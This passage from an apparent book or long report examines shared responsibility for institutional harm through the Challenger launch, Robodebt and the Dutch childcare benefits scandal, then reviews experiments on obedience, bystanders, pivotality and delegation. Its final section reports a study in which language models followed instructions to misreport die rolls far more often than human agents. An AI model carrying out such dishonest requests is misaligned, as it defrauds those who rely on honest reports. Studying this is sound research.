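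The designers had expected the pressure to close the joint. Tests in 1977 showed that it opened the joint instead, and engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, judged the design unacceptable. NASA did not accept their judgement, according to the Rogers Commission, and Thiokol did not accept that the tests had revealed a serious flaw. The shuttle began flying in 1981, and engineers soon found damaged rings when they took apart boosters recovered from the sea.

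| Date of flight | What engineers found | What they and their managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a first ring | Tests showed that a ring with deeper damage would still seal, so flights could continue |
| 1984 | Similar damage on several flights | The damage was within the tested limit, so it was acceptable |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas had blown past first rings and left soot in front of the second | Thiokol noted that cold made this more likely, but called the risk acceptable |
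| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, a first ring had failed to seal and gas had damaged the second | Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it before each flight |

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, so in 1981 any damage counted as a departure from it. Engineers studied the damage, calculated a safety margin and recommended flying. After that, they counted new damage as a departure only if it was worse than what they had already accepted. By 1985 they were accepting damage that would have alarmed them in 1981.

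Nobody in this sequence had to hide anything or break a rule. Engineers reported the damage at formal reviews before each flight, and reviewers approved the launches. The successful flights seemed to confirm the engineers' reasoning. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared relying on past successes to Russian roulette, since surviving one shot is no evidence that the next one is safe. Vaughan disagreed, writing in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that engineering analysis as well as the successful missions had convinced people it was safe to fly. She called the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

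Some engineers were alarmed. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his superiors in a memo that a failed joint could cost lives, and Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seal. But the company did not recommend grounding the shuttle while the team worked. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and wanted to fly 24 a year by 1990. Delay was expensive for everyone involved. On the scale of central direction, the flight schedule was a rewarded aim.

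### The conference on the eve of launch

Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that NASA called off a launch attempt at about one in the afternoon on 27 January. The forecast for the next morning was far below freezing, which worried Thiokol's engineers. That evening, about thirty people at Thiokol, Marshall and the launch site in Florida discussed the cold by telephone.

Thiokol's engineers presented their charts and recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the joint in the January 1985 launch. Mulloy objected that the evidence did not support such a limit. The worst leak had happened on the coldest flight, but gas had also got past a ring at 75 degrees. He also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch condition the night before a launch.

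Thiokol's people then left the line to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without asking the engineers to agree. Thiokol came back on the line after half an hour and recommended a launch, and Marshall asked for the recommendation in writing.

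Mulloy and his superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, did not tell the higher officials who gave final approval about the dispute. Those officials therefore did not know that Thiokol had at first advised in writing against the launch, or that its engineers still opposed it. They also knew little about the recent history of the O-rings and had not clearly understood a separate warning from Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle, about ice on the launch pad. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The air temperature at liftoff was 36 degrees.

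### Mistake or misconduct

The Commission blamed both the system and people within it. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticised Marshall for keeping serious problems to itself. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall Center, the Commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had failed to prevent an accident that was predictable because they had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed the Commission's work later in 1986 and put less weight on poor communication. It concluded that senior people at NASA and its contractors had made poor technical decisions for years.

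Vaughan first read the Commission's findings as evidence of misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine that NASA had looked like a place run by "amoral, calculating managers" (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). She then went through the archives and found that many of the supposed rule violations were not violations. Waivers, for instance, were an official procedure that NASA used for many parts, and managers recorded them openly. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the accident resulted from mistake, not misconduct.

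She gives three reasons for the mistake. The group working on the joint had built up its own belief that the risk was acceptable. NASA and its contractors treated schedules and cost limits as a normal part of engineering. Information was scattered among offices, and officials higher up saw only summaries. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short account of the book on the patient safety website PSNet, emphasises knowledge confined to separate parts of the organisation and a habit of explaining away unwanted test results.

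Vaughan's explanation works well for 1981 to 1985, when the engineers themselves recommended flying with damaged rings, but it is less persuasive for the night before the launch. By then the managers knew that the people who understood the joint best had said not to launch. Vaughan replies that NASA's engineers had learned to distrust any argument without numbers, and that Thiokol's charts could not prove that cold was the cause. On her account, Mulloy and Reinartz also followed the reporting rules, which did not require them to tell their superiors about a disagreement that the contractor had settled. However, the rules still allowed them to do so.

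The charts were weak because they compared only flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both cold and warm weather. Nobody noticed this flaw at the time. When the Commission added the flights without damage, the pattern became clear. All four flights with joints at 63 degrees or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or warmer. Thiokol's engineers had these figures but did not put them together that night. If they had, the managers would have found the figures much harder to dismiss.

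The managers therefore knowingly overrode the engineers only in the narrow sense that they knew the engineers objected and went ahead anyway. There is no good evidence that any of them expected the shuttle to be destroyed, and they had strong reasons to avoid it. Their fault was to demand proof that the launch was dangerous, when the reviews were meant to establish that it was safe.

### How averaging created false debts

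Robodebt was a programme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Centrelink, the agency that paid the benefits, calculated how much a person was entitled to each fortnight from their earnings in that fortnight. Officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, wanted to find people who had reported too little income. The tax office had figures for recipients' earnings, but usually only for a whole year.

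The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. A computer took a person's earnings for the year and divided them equally across its 26 fortnights. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain, and demanded repayment if they could not disprove the figure.

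Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no income and receives the full A$500 each time. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the year she has earned A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

Using this average, the computer counts her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she was unemployed. On that income, her benefit should have been A$450 lower, which is half of A$900. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The law also allowed a 10 per cent penalty if a person had failed to give information about her income, which would add A$585.

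Many people were in her position. According to Austaxpolicy, about 500,000 people started receiving Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, during the financial year 2015–16, and 325,000 stopped. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay is the same all year, but few people on benefits had such steady pay. The department also checked records as far back as 2010–11, so people had to find payslips from employers they had left years before. Officials had previously treated a difference in the income figures as a reason for staff to look at a file, but under Robodebt they left the person concerned to show that the difference was innocent.

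The expected savings were unrealistic too. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, a campaign group, the Royal Commission on the scheme explained that officials had assumed hundreds of thousands of differences in the data meant hundreds of thousands of debts. But a difference did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and staff had probably already found most of the real overpayments when they checked some 20,000 of the files for each year.

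### The legal warnings

Two departments mattered. Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind the benefits. The main steps appear in Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* and in the papers that the National Anti-Corruption Commission reviewed:

- In November 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that the proposed averaging did not accord with the legislation. Nothing shows that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.
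- On 16 January 2015, a brief to Marise Payne, the minister for human services, mentioned that the law might have to change.
- In January and February, Social Services told Human Services directly that it was concerned about this.
- On 20 February, Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, approved further work on the plan. The brief he signed also mentioned the need for a change in the law.
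- On 25 March, a Cabinet committee approved the plan as one of 51 budget proposals from the portfolio. The proposal mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

The warning therefore disappeared in the five weeks between the minister's brief and the Cabinet proposal. Human Services expected to carry out 866,857 checks and save about A$1 billion, and a new law would have meant delay and a parliamentary debate. Morrison had publicly promised to be tough on welfare fraud. On the scale of central direction, this case counts as a rewarded aim until Morrison and the Cabinet committee approved the scheme, and as general authorisation after that. The committee did not know what it was authorising.

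By the end of 2016 newspapers were full of stories about people with false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Officials from Social Services met his staff on 16 January 2017 and did not mention the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice in February, the officials sent the 2014 advice with a new opinion that supported the scheme. They said Human Services had changed its plan since 2014. The Royal Commission found that this was false, and that someone had pressured the lawyer who wrote the new opinion. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law.

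Tribunal members had also begun to reject averaged debts. The department did not appeal, and nobody published these first-instance decisions, so each one helped only the person who had brought the case. In 2018 Renee Leon, the new head of Human Services, asked her chief counsel whether the scheme was lawful. Victoria Legal Aid meanwhile took the question to the Federal Court, arguing that earnings over a year were irrelevant to a benefit that by law was calculated fortnightly. The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and by the end of November the government had given up the case and the scheme.

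### Findings against individuals

The government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of one of them, Felicity de Somerville, in 2017.

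Commissioner Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, heard 115 witnesses before publishing the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, she identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices and was confident there had been other such tragedies. QLS Proctor, a lawyers' magazine, quotes her finding of "venality, incompetence and cowardice" in the scheme's history. She accused two later ministers of misleading the media and another of failing to make sure the scheme was legal, but thought Payne could not reasonably have been expected to know of the legal concerns.

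In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 not to pursue the referrals. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, the Commission said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not punish anyone. After complaints, the Commission's inspector ruled that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired High Court judge then reconsidered the referrals and recommended investigating all of them. The results came out in March 2026.

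| Person | Conduct that the Robodebt Royal Commission referred | Finding of the National Anti-Corruption Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, manager at Human Services | Helped to word a Cabinet proposal that left out averaging and the legal problem | Corrupt: intentionally misled officials at Social Services |
| Serena Wilson, senior official at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
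| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Held back unwelcome legal advice in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legality in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet, then tried to keep the legal problem from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
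| Scott Morrison, minister | May have known that the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly failed to ask | Not corrupt |

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) took the result as clearing him of misleading Cabinet. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the investigators blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to spot the misleading advice. This is plausible, because a minister who read in February that a plan might need a new law, and in March saw a proposal that didn't mention one, could honestly suppose that his officials had solved the problem, though he could also have asked them how.

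The investigators had to decide whether someone had harmed the honest or impartial work of public officials, or had breached public trust, and they wanted strong evidence for so serious a charge. A person could therefore behave badly without being found corrupt. One allegation was that Campbell had told the consultants PwC not to deliver a nearly finished report. None of the eight documents PwC handed over recorded such an instruction. People can give instructions orally, so this is only weak evidence that Campbell gave none, but a finding of corruption needs more than a suspicious gap in the records.

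Nobody will face trial as a result. The Commission concluded that it had too little admissible evidence against Withnell or Wilson, because a criminal court could not use the key admissions they had made during its investigation. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the Commission for hearing 39 witnesses in private, and notes that courts in New South Wales have jailed politicians who had earlier testified at public corruption hearings. Separately, the Australian Public Service Commission found in September 2024 that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell and Leon, had breached the code of conduct. Many had left by then, and a department can fine or demote only its current employees.

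The victims have had more success in the civil courts. In 2020 the government settled a class action and, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) notes, reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. Victoria Legal Aid (2020) put the refunds at A$721 million for 373,000 people, about A$1,900 each. The Royal Commission later wrote that there appeared to be elements of misfeasance in public office, a deliberate abuse of official power. Victims' lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

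### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working Dutch parents can receive a childcare allowance. The tax service pays it in advance, based on the family's income, and checks the costs afterwards. Parents must pay part of the bill themselves. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax service reclaimed the allowance from tens of thousands of families, often for small errors, and many of them owed tens of thousands of euros.

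The damage came mainly from a rule known as "all or nothing". If a family had childcare costs of €12,000 for the year, the allowance might cover €10,000. If the parents could prove they had paid all but €500 of the costs, a proportionate rule would reduce the allowance in proportion to the unproven costs, and the family would repay about €417. Under all or nothing, the tax service decided that parents who could not prove full payment had no right to any allowance, and reclaimed the whole €10,000. If it also judged that they had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused them an ordinary repayment plan.

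The Dutch parliament investigated twice. A committee under Chris van Dam published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and a second under Michiel van Nispen published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law") in February 2024. Both committees blamed all three branches of the state, including parliament itself.

Legislators had passed strict benefits laws that did not let officials make exceptions for hardship. In 2013 a television programme revealed that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim allowances and then leave. Members of parliament demanded a crackdown, and the government introduced one. Its fraud policy then treated honest parents with missing receipts much like gang members, though probably few of the politicians who demanded the crackdown were thinking of such parents.

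Tax officials read the law in the harshest way and set up a team to pursue childcare agencies that they suspected of helping parents cheat. In 2014 the team stopped payments to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, many of them with a Turkish background, before looking properly at each case. The National Ombudsman condemned this in August 2017 and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the tax service, had told her managers much the same in a memo five months earlier, but they did not follow her advice. Parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

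The tax service also used a computer model to choose which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier checks and gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

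The model was only partly to blame. It influenced whom officials examined, but the rule determined what happened to a family that failed the check, and officials had applied that rule for years before they had the model. The families in Eindhoven got into trouble because people, not the model, suspected their agency. Still, the model and the rule made each other worse, since a biased selection does much more harm when the penalty for a missing receipt is a year's allowance. Each official who opened a high-scoring file could also regard the choice of that file as somebody else's work.

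The courts could have stopped this, but the highest court for such cases, a division of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years, and lower courts followed. In October 2019 the division reversed its position and held that the law allowed proportionate recovery. Parliament had not changed the relevant text, so the judges could have read it that way earlier. The division later admitted that it had kept to its strict reading for too long, and its president apologised.

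Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but he won the election two months later and formed another government. Also in January, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax service. Dutch law largely protects state bodies from prosecution for carrying out public tasks, the immunity that Bovens described.

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, and it later paid off many of their debts. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 officials had recognised over 40,000 of them. Parents with larger losses must go through a further procedure, and many were still waiting for a final settlement at the start of 2026. The government first estimated the cost at about half a billion euros, but it has risen well above five billion. Sandra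 Palmen has been one of the ministers in charge of this work since December 2024.

### Who was ignorant, and who kept others ignorant

Real ignorance played the largest part in the Challenger case. The officials who gave the final approval did not know about the evening conference, and even the engineers who opposed the launch could not say how likely the joint was to fail. Mulloy and Reinartz kept the dispute from their superiors. Vaughan and the Commission disagree about whether the two men suppressed a warning or followed an ordinary reporting rule.

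Robodebt fits the strict many-hands claim worst of the three. The lawyers at Social Services had described the exact defect before the scheme began. Some of the people who later approved or defended the scheme did not know this, partly because others had misled them. Withnell's conduct in 2015 kept Social Services from giving Cabinet a proper warning, and Wilson's in 2017 helped to produce a favourable report from the Ombudsman, which people inside government could then cite as proof that nothing was wrong. A division of labour made both deceptions easier but does not excuse them. Still, two people cannot account for more than four years of unlawful debts, because the scheme also depended on lawyers who left their advice in draft and managers who did not ask for it.

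The Dutch officials and judges could least claim ignorance of the rule, because they applied it openly and the courts approved it in published judgments. But most of them never saw all the families together. A judge saw one parent with one missing receipt, and a member of parliament saw a total for recovered fraud. Of the three cases, this is the closest to harm from many local goals, and the hardest in which to name one person without whom the harm would not have happened. Palmen's managers come nearest, but most of the damage had been done by March 2017.

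Investigators look back at these events knowing how they ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who are told the outcome of an event think it was more predictable than people who aren't told do, and that they are mostly unaware of the effect. This is a particular danger in the Challenger case because the shuttle had hundreds of other parts whose failure could have destroyed it, and engineers worried about many of them. The Commission collected the memos about the joint because the joint failed. A fair judgement of Mulloy would also require knowing how many equally worried memos he had received about parts that kept working.

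Vaughan tried to avoid this by reconstructing what people knew at each step. She had unusually extensive NASA records to work from, as she told Times Higher Education in *Risk in the rules*. Her method has the opposite weakness, because an account that adopts the participants' point of view can make almost any decision look reasonable, and the participants had good reason to remember their decisions as sincere.

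Hindsight matters much less for Robodebt, because anyone who read the 2014 advice when it was written could have seen that averaging might be illegal, without knowing about the later suicides or refunds. The Robodebt Royal Commission therefore recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs a new law and that departments attach any legal advice on that question. Under this rule, an official who wants to keep a warning from Cabinet has to remove a document or write a false statement, and an investigator can later find out who did it.

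## Controlled experiments on shared decisions, delegation and vague goals

Experimenters can vary who makes a decision or how the work is divided, and compare what volunteers do, on a small scale. Nobody can do this with past events, such as by rerunning the conference before the Challenger launch with different managers, or by having each Dutch tax official handle a family's whole case alone.

### Shocks with and without an order

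In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited men from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he told them was a study of memory. Each participant played a teacher and was told to give another man, the learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Milgram ran more than twenty versions of the experiment, and three of them are directly relevant to central direction.

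| Version | What the participant did | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Raised the shock one step after each wrong answer, as the experimenter instructed | 26 of 40 |
| Free choice | Gave a shock of any strength he liked after each wrong answer | 1 of 40 |
| Subsidiary task | Did another part of the test while a second "teacher", also an actor, gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |

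The standard version involves an explicit order, whereas the free-choice version is closer to general authorisation because the experimenter permitted every shock on the board and let the participant choose. Left to choose, 38 of the 40 men never went beyond 150 volts, the point at which the learner first protested strongly.

However, nobody gained anything by giving a stronger shock either. The free-choice version is much like the severity contest when the superior ignores severity, where contestants also choose the mildest course. Greiser had permission in the Warthegau, but he also had a rival, and a leader to impress. We can therefore infer little from Milgram's result about officials who have both general authorisation and a career to advance.

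Milgram thought the subsidiary task came closest to the way a bureaucracy works. He concluded that the manager of a destructive organisation could leave the violence to the most callous people, since the rest would do the supporting work. But in this version the participant no longer gave the shocks and also watched someone else obey. Another of Milgram's experiments showed that example matters a great deal: when two other "teachers" refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. Some of the increase from 26 to 37 may therefore come from the other man's example rather than from the division of labour.

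The most serious doubt about Milgram's data is whether participants believed the shocks were real. In his follow-up survey, 56 per cent said they had fully believed that the learner was in pain, and another 24 per cent had some doubts but thought he probably was. In 2020, the psychologist Gina Perry and her colleagues reanalysed unpublished records from Milgram's archive and found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Perry had also listened to recordings of the sessions and found that the experimenter often went well beyond the four phrases to keep men from leaving. The figure of 26 in 40 therefore probably overstates how many people would obey an order to torture someone. Comparisons between versions of the experiment are more reliable because these problems affected all of them, though perhaps not equally.

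A second dispute concerns why people continued. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70 per cent of his participants were ready to go further. But he and his colleagues later found that everyone who heard the experimenter's fourth phrase, the only one worded as a direct command, refused. Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue from results like this that Milgram's participants continued more to help with a scientific project they thought worthwhile than to obey.

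If they are right, these men were closer to working towards the Führer than to obedience. But the men in the free-choice version were helping with the same project, and they gave only mild shocks. A worthy aim evidently wasn't enough to make men give stronger shocks unless someone told them the aim required it.

### Other people who could act

In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané published the best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility, the feeling of being less responsible because others could act. Students in New York each sat alone in a room and talked about college life over an intercom. One of the speakers then seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. All the voices except the participant's own were recordings, so Darley and Latané could control how many other people each participant thought were listening.

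Of the 13 participants who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the voice broke off. Among the 26 who believed one other person was listening, 62 per cent did so, and among the 13 who believed there were four others, 31 per cent did. Many of those who did nothing were trembling or sweating when the experimenter came in, and asked whether the victim was all right.

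These figures give each listener's chance of seeking help, but a victim needs only one listener to act. Suppose that five people hear a seizure and that each independently has a 31 per cent chance of seeking help. The chance that none of them does is 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16 per cent, so the victim would get help in about 84 per cent of cases. That is almost exactly the figure when only one person hears the seizure, even though each person in the larger group was much less likely to act.

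Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be helped?*, noted that half a century of research had focused on how likely an individual is to help, and had revealed little about how likely it is that at least one person will. They studied security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. The footage is better evidence about real emergencies than experiments that use a recorded voice, but PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* lists three limits that the researchers acknowledge. They counted even a calming touch as intervention. The footage came from areas full of bars, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The study was also observational, so it could not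 show that a larger crowd caused more people to step in.

A large organisation is likely to contain someone who will object, but that protects the victims only if one objection is enough to stop the harm. A bystander can often end a fight by pulling two people apart, but Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol and Sandra Palmen at the Dutch tax service both objected and had no power to stop anything.

### When one refusal changes nothing

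In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), the economists Falk, Neuber and Szech tested what people do when one person's refusal is not enough to prevent harm. They offered each of 252 participants, mainly university students in Bonn, €10 to let a healthy young mouse die. The participants first read how gas would kill the mouse and watched a video of the process. Anyone who refused the money saved a mouse, which the researchers kept in good conditions. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

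In one version, 124 people each decided whether one mouse would be killed. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Everyone chose privately and at the same time, and everyone who agreed to the killing received €10. If even one person in a group agreed, all eight mice died. A person was pivotal, meaning that their refusal would save the mice, only if the other seven also refused.

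Of those deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups, even though group members were agreeing to eight deaths rather than one. None of the 16 groups saved its mice.

This last result is weaker evidence about people's morals than it seems. If people in groups had been exactly as willing to refuse as those deciding alone, the chance that all eight members of a group refused would have been 0.54 to the eighth power, or about 0.7 per cent, so nearly all the mice would have died anyway. Most of the extra deaths came from the group rule, which let the least scrupulous member decide for everyone. The share of people who did not refuse rose by less, from 46.0 per cent among those deciding alone to 58.6 per cent in groups, an increase that would arise by chance about one time in 25 if groups made no difference.

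Falk and colleagues explain this increase with a simple calculation. Suppose a participant would give up €50 to prevent the eight deaths. If her choice alone decides the outcome, she refuses the €10. If she thinks the other seven have only a 10 per cent chance of all refusing, she expects her own refusal to prevent the deaths one time in ten. Refusing is then worth €5 to her on average, so she takes the €10. In general, a person who reasons this way takes the money when *p* × *c* is €10 or less, where *p* is the chance that her choice decides the outcome and *c* is the value she puts on the eight lives.

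As this predicts, participants who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal were much more likely to take the money. But the researchers asked participants to estimate how likely they were to be pivotal only after they had chosen. Someone who had just agreed to kill eight mice had a motive to believe that the others would have done it anyway. In a second experiment, about donations to children with cancer, uninvolved observers made similar estimates to the participants. This suggests that the estimates weren't simply excuses, though some may have been.

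If anything, most people overestimated their power. About half of those in groups put their chance of being pivotal above 10 per cent. Given how often people took the money, the true chance was about 0.2 per cent. A group that learned from experience how small the chance was might behave worse. In the donation experiment, people became more selfish the second time they chose if they were in groups, but not if they decided alone. When group members chose in turn, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that someone had already taken it.

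Falk and colleagues call the excuse "replacement logic" and compare it with what German doctors at Auschwitz told the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. The doctors chose which prisoners would be killed immediately, and often said that the killing would have gone on without them. They may well have been right, but whether that excuses them is a moral question.

But many organisations follow the opposite rule, under which every official must approve. In the solvent warehouse example, the company needed all four approvals, so any one official could have stopped the warehouse. That official cannot honestly say that refusing would have made no difference, unless someone above would have overruled her.

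### Handing over the decision

People can also distance themselves from a harmful choice by giving it to somebody else. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) let participants repeatedly divide money between themselves and a recipient, or hire an agent to divide it for them. Across three experiments, recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and often close to nothing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022), this happened because participants tended to choose the agents who gave away the least.

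This is the simplest form of the market in Breton and Wintrobe's model. Participants didn't have to tell an agent to be mean, because they could hire a meaner one next time, and the agents could see that being mean got them hired. Participants could feel that they hadn't taken the money from the recipient themselves, and agents could feel that they were only doing their jobs.

Delegation does not always have this effect. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let people choose whether to divide the money themselves or pass the decision to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Perhaps the people most determined to keep the money felt no need to have someone else make the selfish choice for them. If so, delegation matters most for people who want a selfish result but would be uncomfortable bringing it about themselves, and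 how they choose their agents matters as much as the delegation itself.

A person who delegates may also hope to escape other people's anger. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with students in Zurich. Each group of four had 20 points to divide, with each point worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair division of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave the first two players 9 points each and the last two 1 point each. He could instead hand the choice to the second player, who could not refuse it. In some sessions, one of the last two players could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

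When the first player chose the unfair division himself, he lost 4.27 points on average. When he delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair division, the first player lost only 1.31 points and the second lost 3.96. The first player gained the same amount from the unfair division in both cases, and he could have prevented it.

First players seem to have anticipated this. Only 17 per cent delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56 per cent when somebody could. In another version, 96 participants played ten rounds. The punishers did not recognise that first players were delegating to avoid punishment, and delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

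When punishment was possible, however, the option to delegate hardly changed how often the division was unfair. It was unfair in 38 per cent of groups without delegation and 39 per cent with it, because most of the second players chose fairly. Delegation mainly changed who was punished for unfair divisions. Hamman and colleagues found worse outcomes, but their participants could choose agents based on their past behaviour, whereas a first player in Zurich had to take whoever was in his group. A superior who wants a harsh result without the blame therefore needs to choose who makes the decision as well as delegate it.

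Bartling and Fischbacher also let the first player leave the choice to a computerised die, which produced the unfair division 40 per cent of the time. When it did, the first player lost 2.98 points, less than when he chose the unfair division himself but more than twice what he lost when another person chose it for him. Participants evidently found it harder to blame a random device than a person. This is a reason to doubt that people can shift blame to a machine as easily as to a subordinate, though a program that seems to make its own decisions may draw more blame than a die.

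### Vague goals for machines

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people different ways to tell a program what they wanted. The study is therefore the most direct test of whether the person at the top behaves worse when he does not have to spell out the harmful act.

In the first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while claiming a six every time paid 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

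| Who reported, and on what instructions | Participants who chose complete honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant, with no program | About 95% |
| The program, following a rule the participant wrote for each number | About 75% |
| The program, imitating one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| The program, following a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat less when cheating would force them to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction removes some of this discomfort. A participant who turns a dial towards profit gets much the same result as one who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6", but never has to state the lie. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though, because even people who had to write out every rule were less honest than people who reported in person. The researchers had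 not expected this fall, from 95 to 75 per cent.

The lowest figure also depends partly on how the researchers counted. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accurate end counted as honest. Someone who moved the dial one notch from that end counted as a partial cheat. Someone who turned it at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or 14 per cent of the time, which is close to the 15 per cent observed. To check for this kind of problem, the researchers analysed the numbers reported instead of the three categories. Their main findings held, as they did when the researchers changed the labels on the dial. The dial did make people less honest, but the fall to 15 per cent may overstate the effect.

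In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their results were very similar to those in the first experiment, with more cheating when people had a dial. The researchers had predicted that the vaguer methods, including the dial, would lead more people to delegate, but they didn't.

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty. That is roughly the rate for written rules and far below the rate for the dial, even though ordinary language lets people be as vague as they like. People seem to cheat more readily when they can select profit as a setting than when they have to think of a vague request themselves. The organisation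 that designs a form or control panel may therefore share responsibility for what its users ask for.

People asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked other people, but the machines complied more often. The researchers paid 975 people to act as agents and follow the instructions they were given. When an instruction asked for the maximum possible cheating, roughly 40 per cent of the human agents carried it out, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 79 per cent for Llama 3.3. Of the 390 people who wrote instructions for a machine, 55 asked for full cheating. At these rates, human agents would have carried out about 22 of those requests, and the three most compliant models about 54 each.

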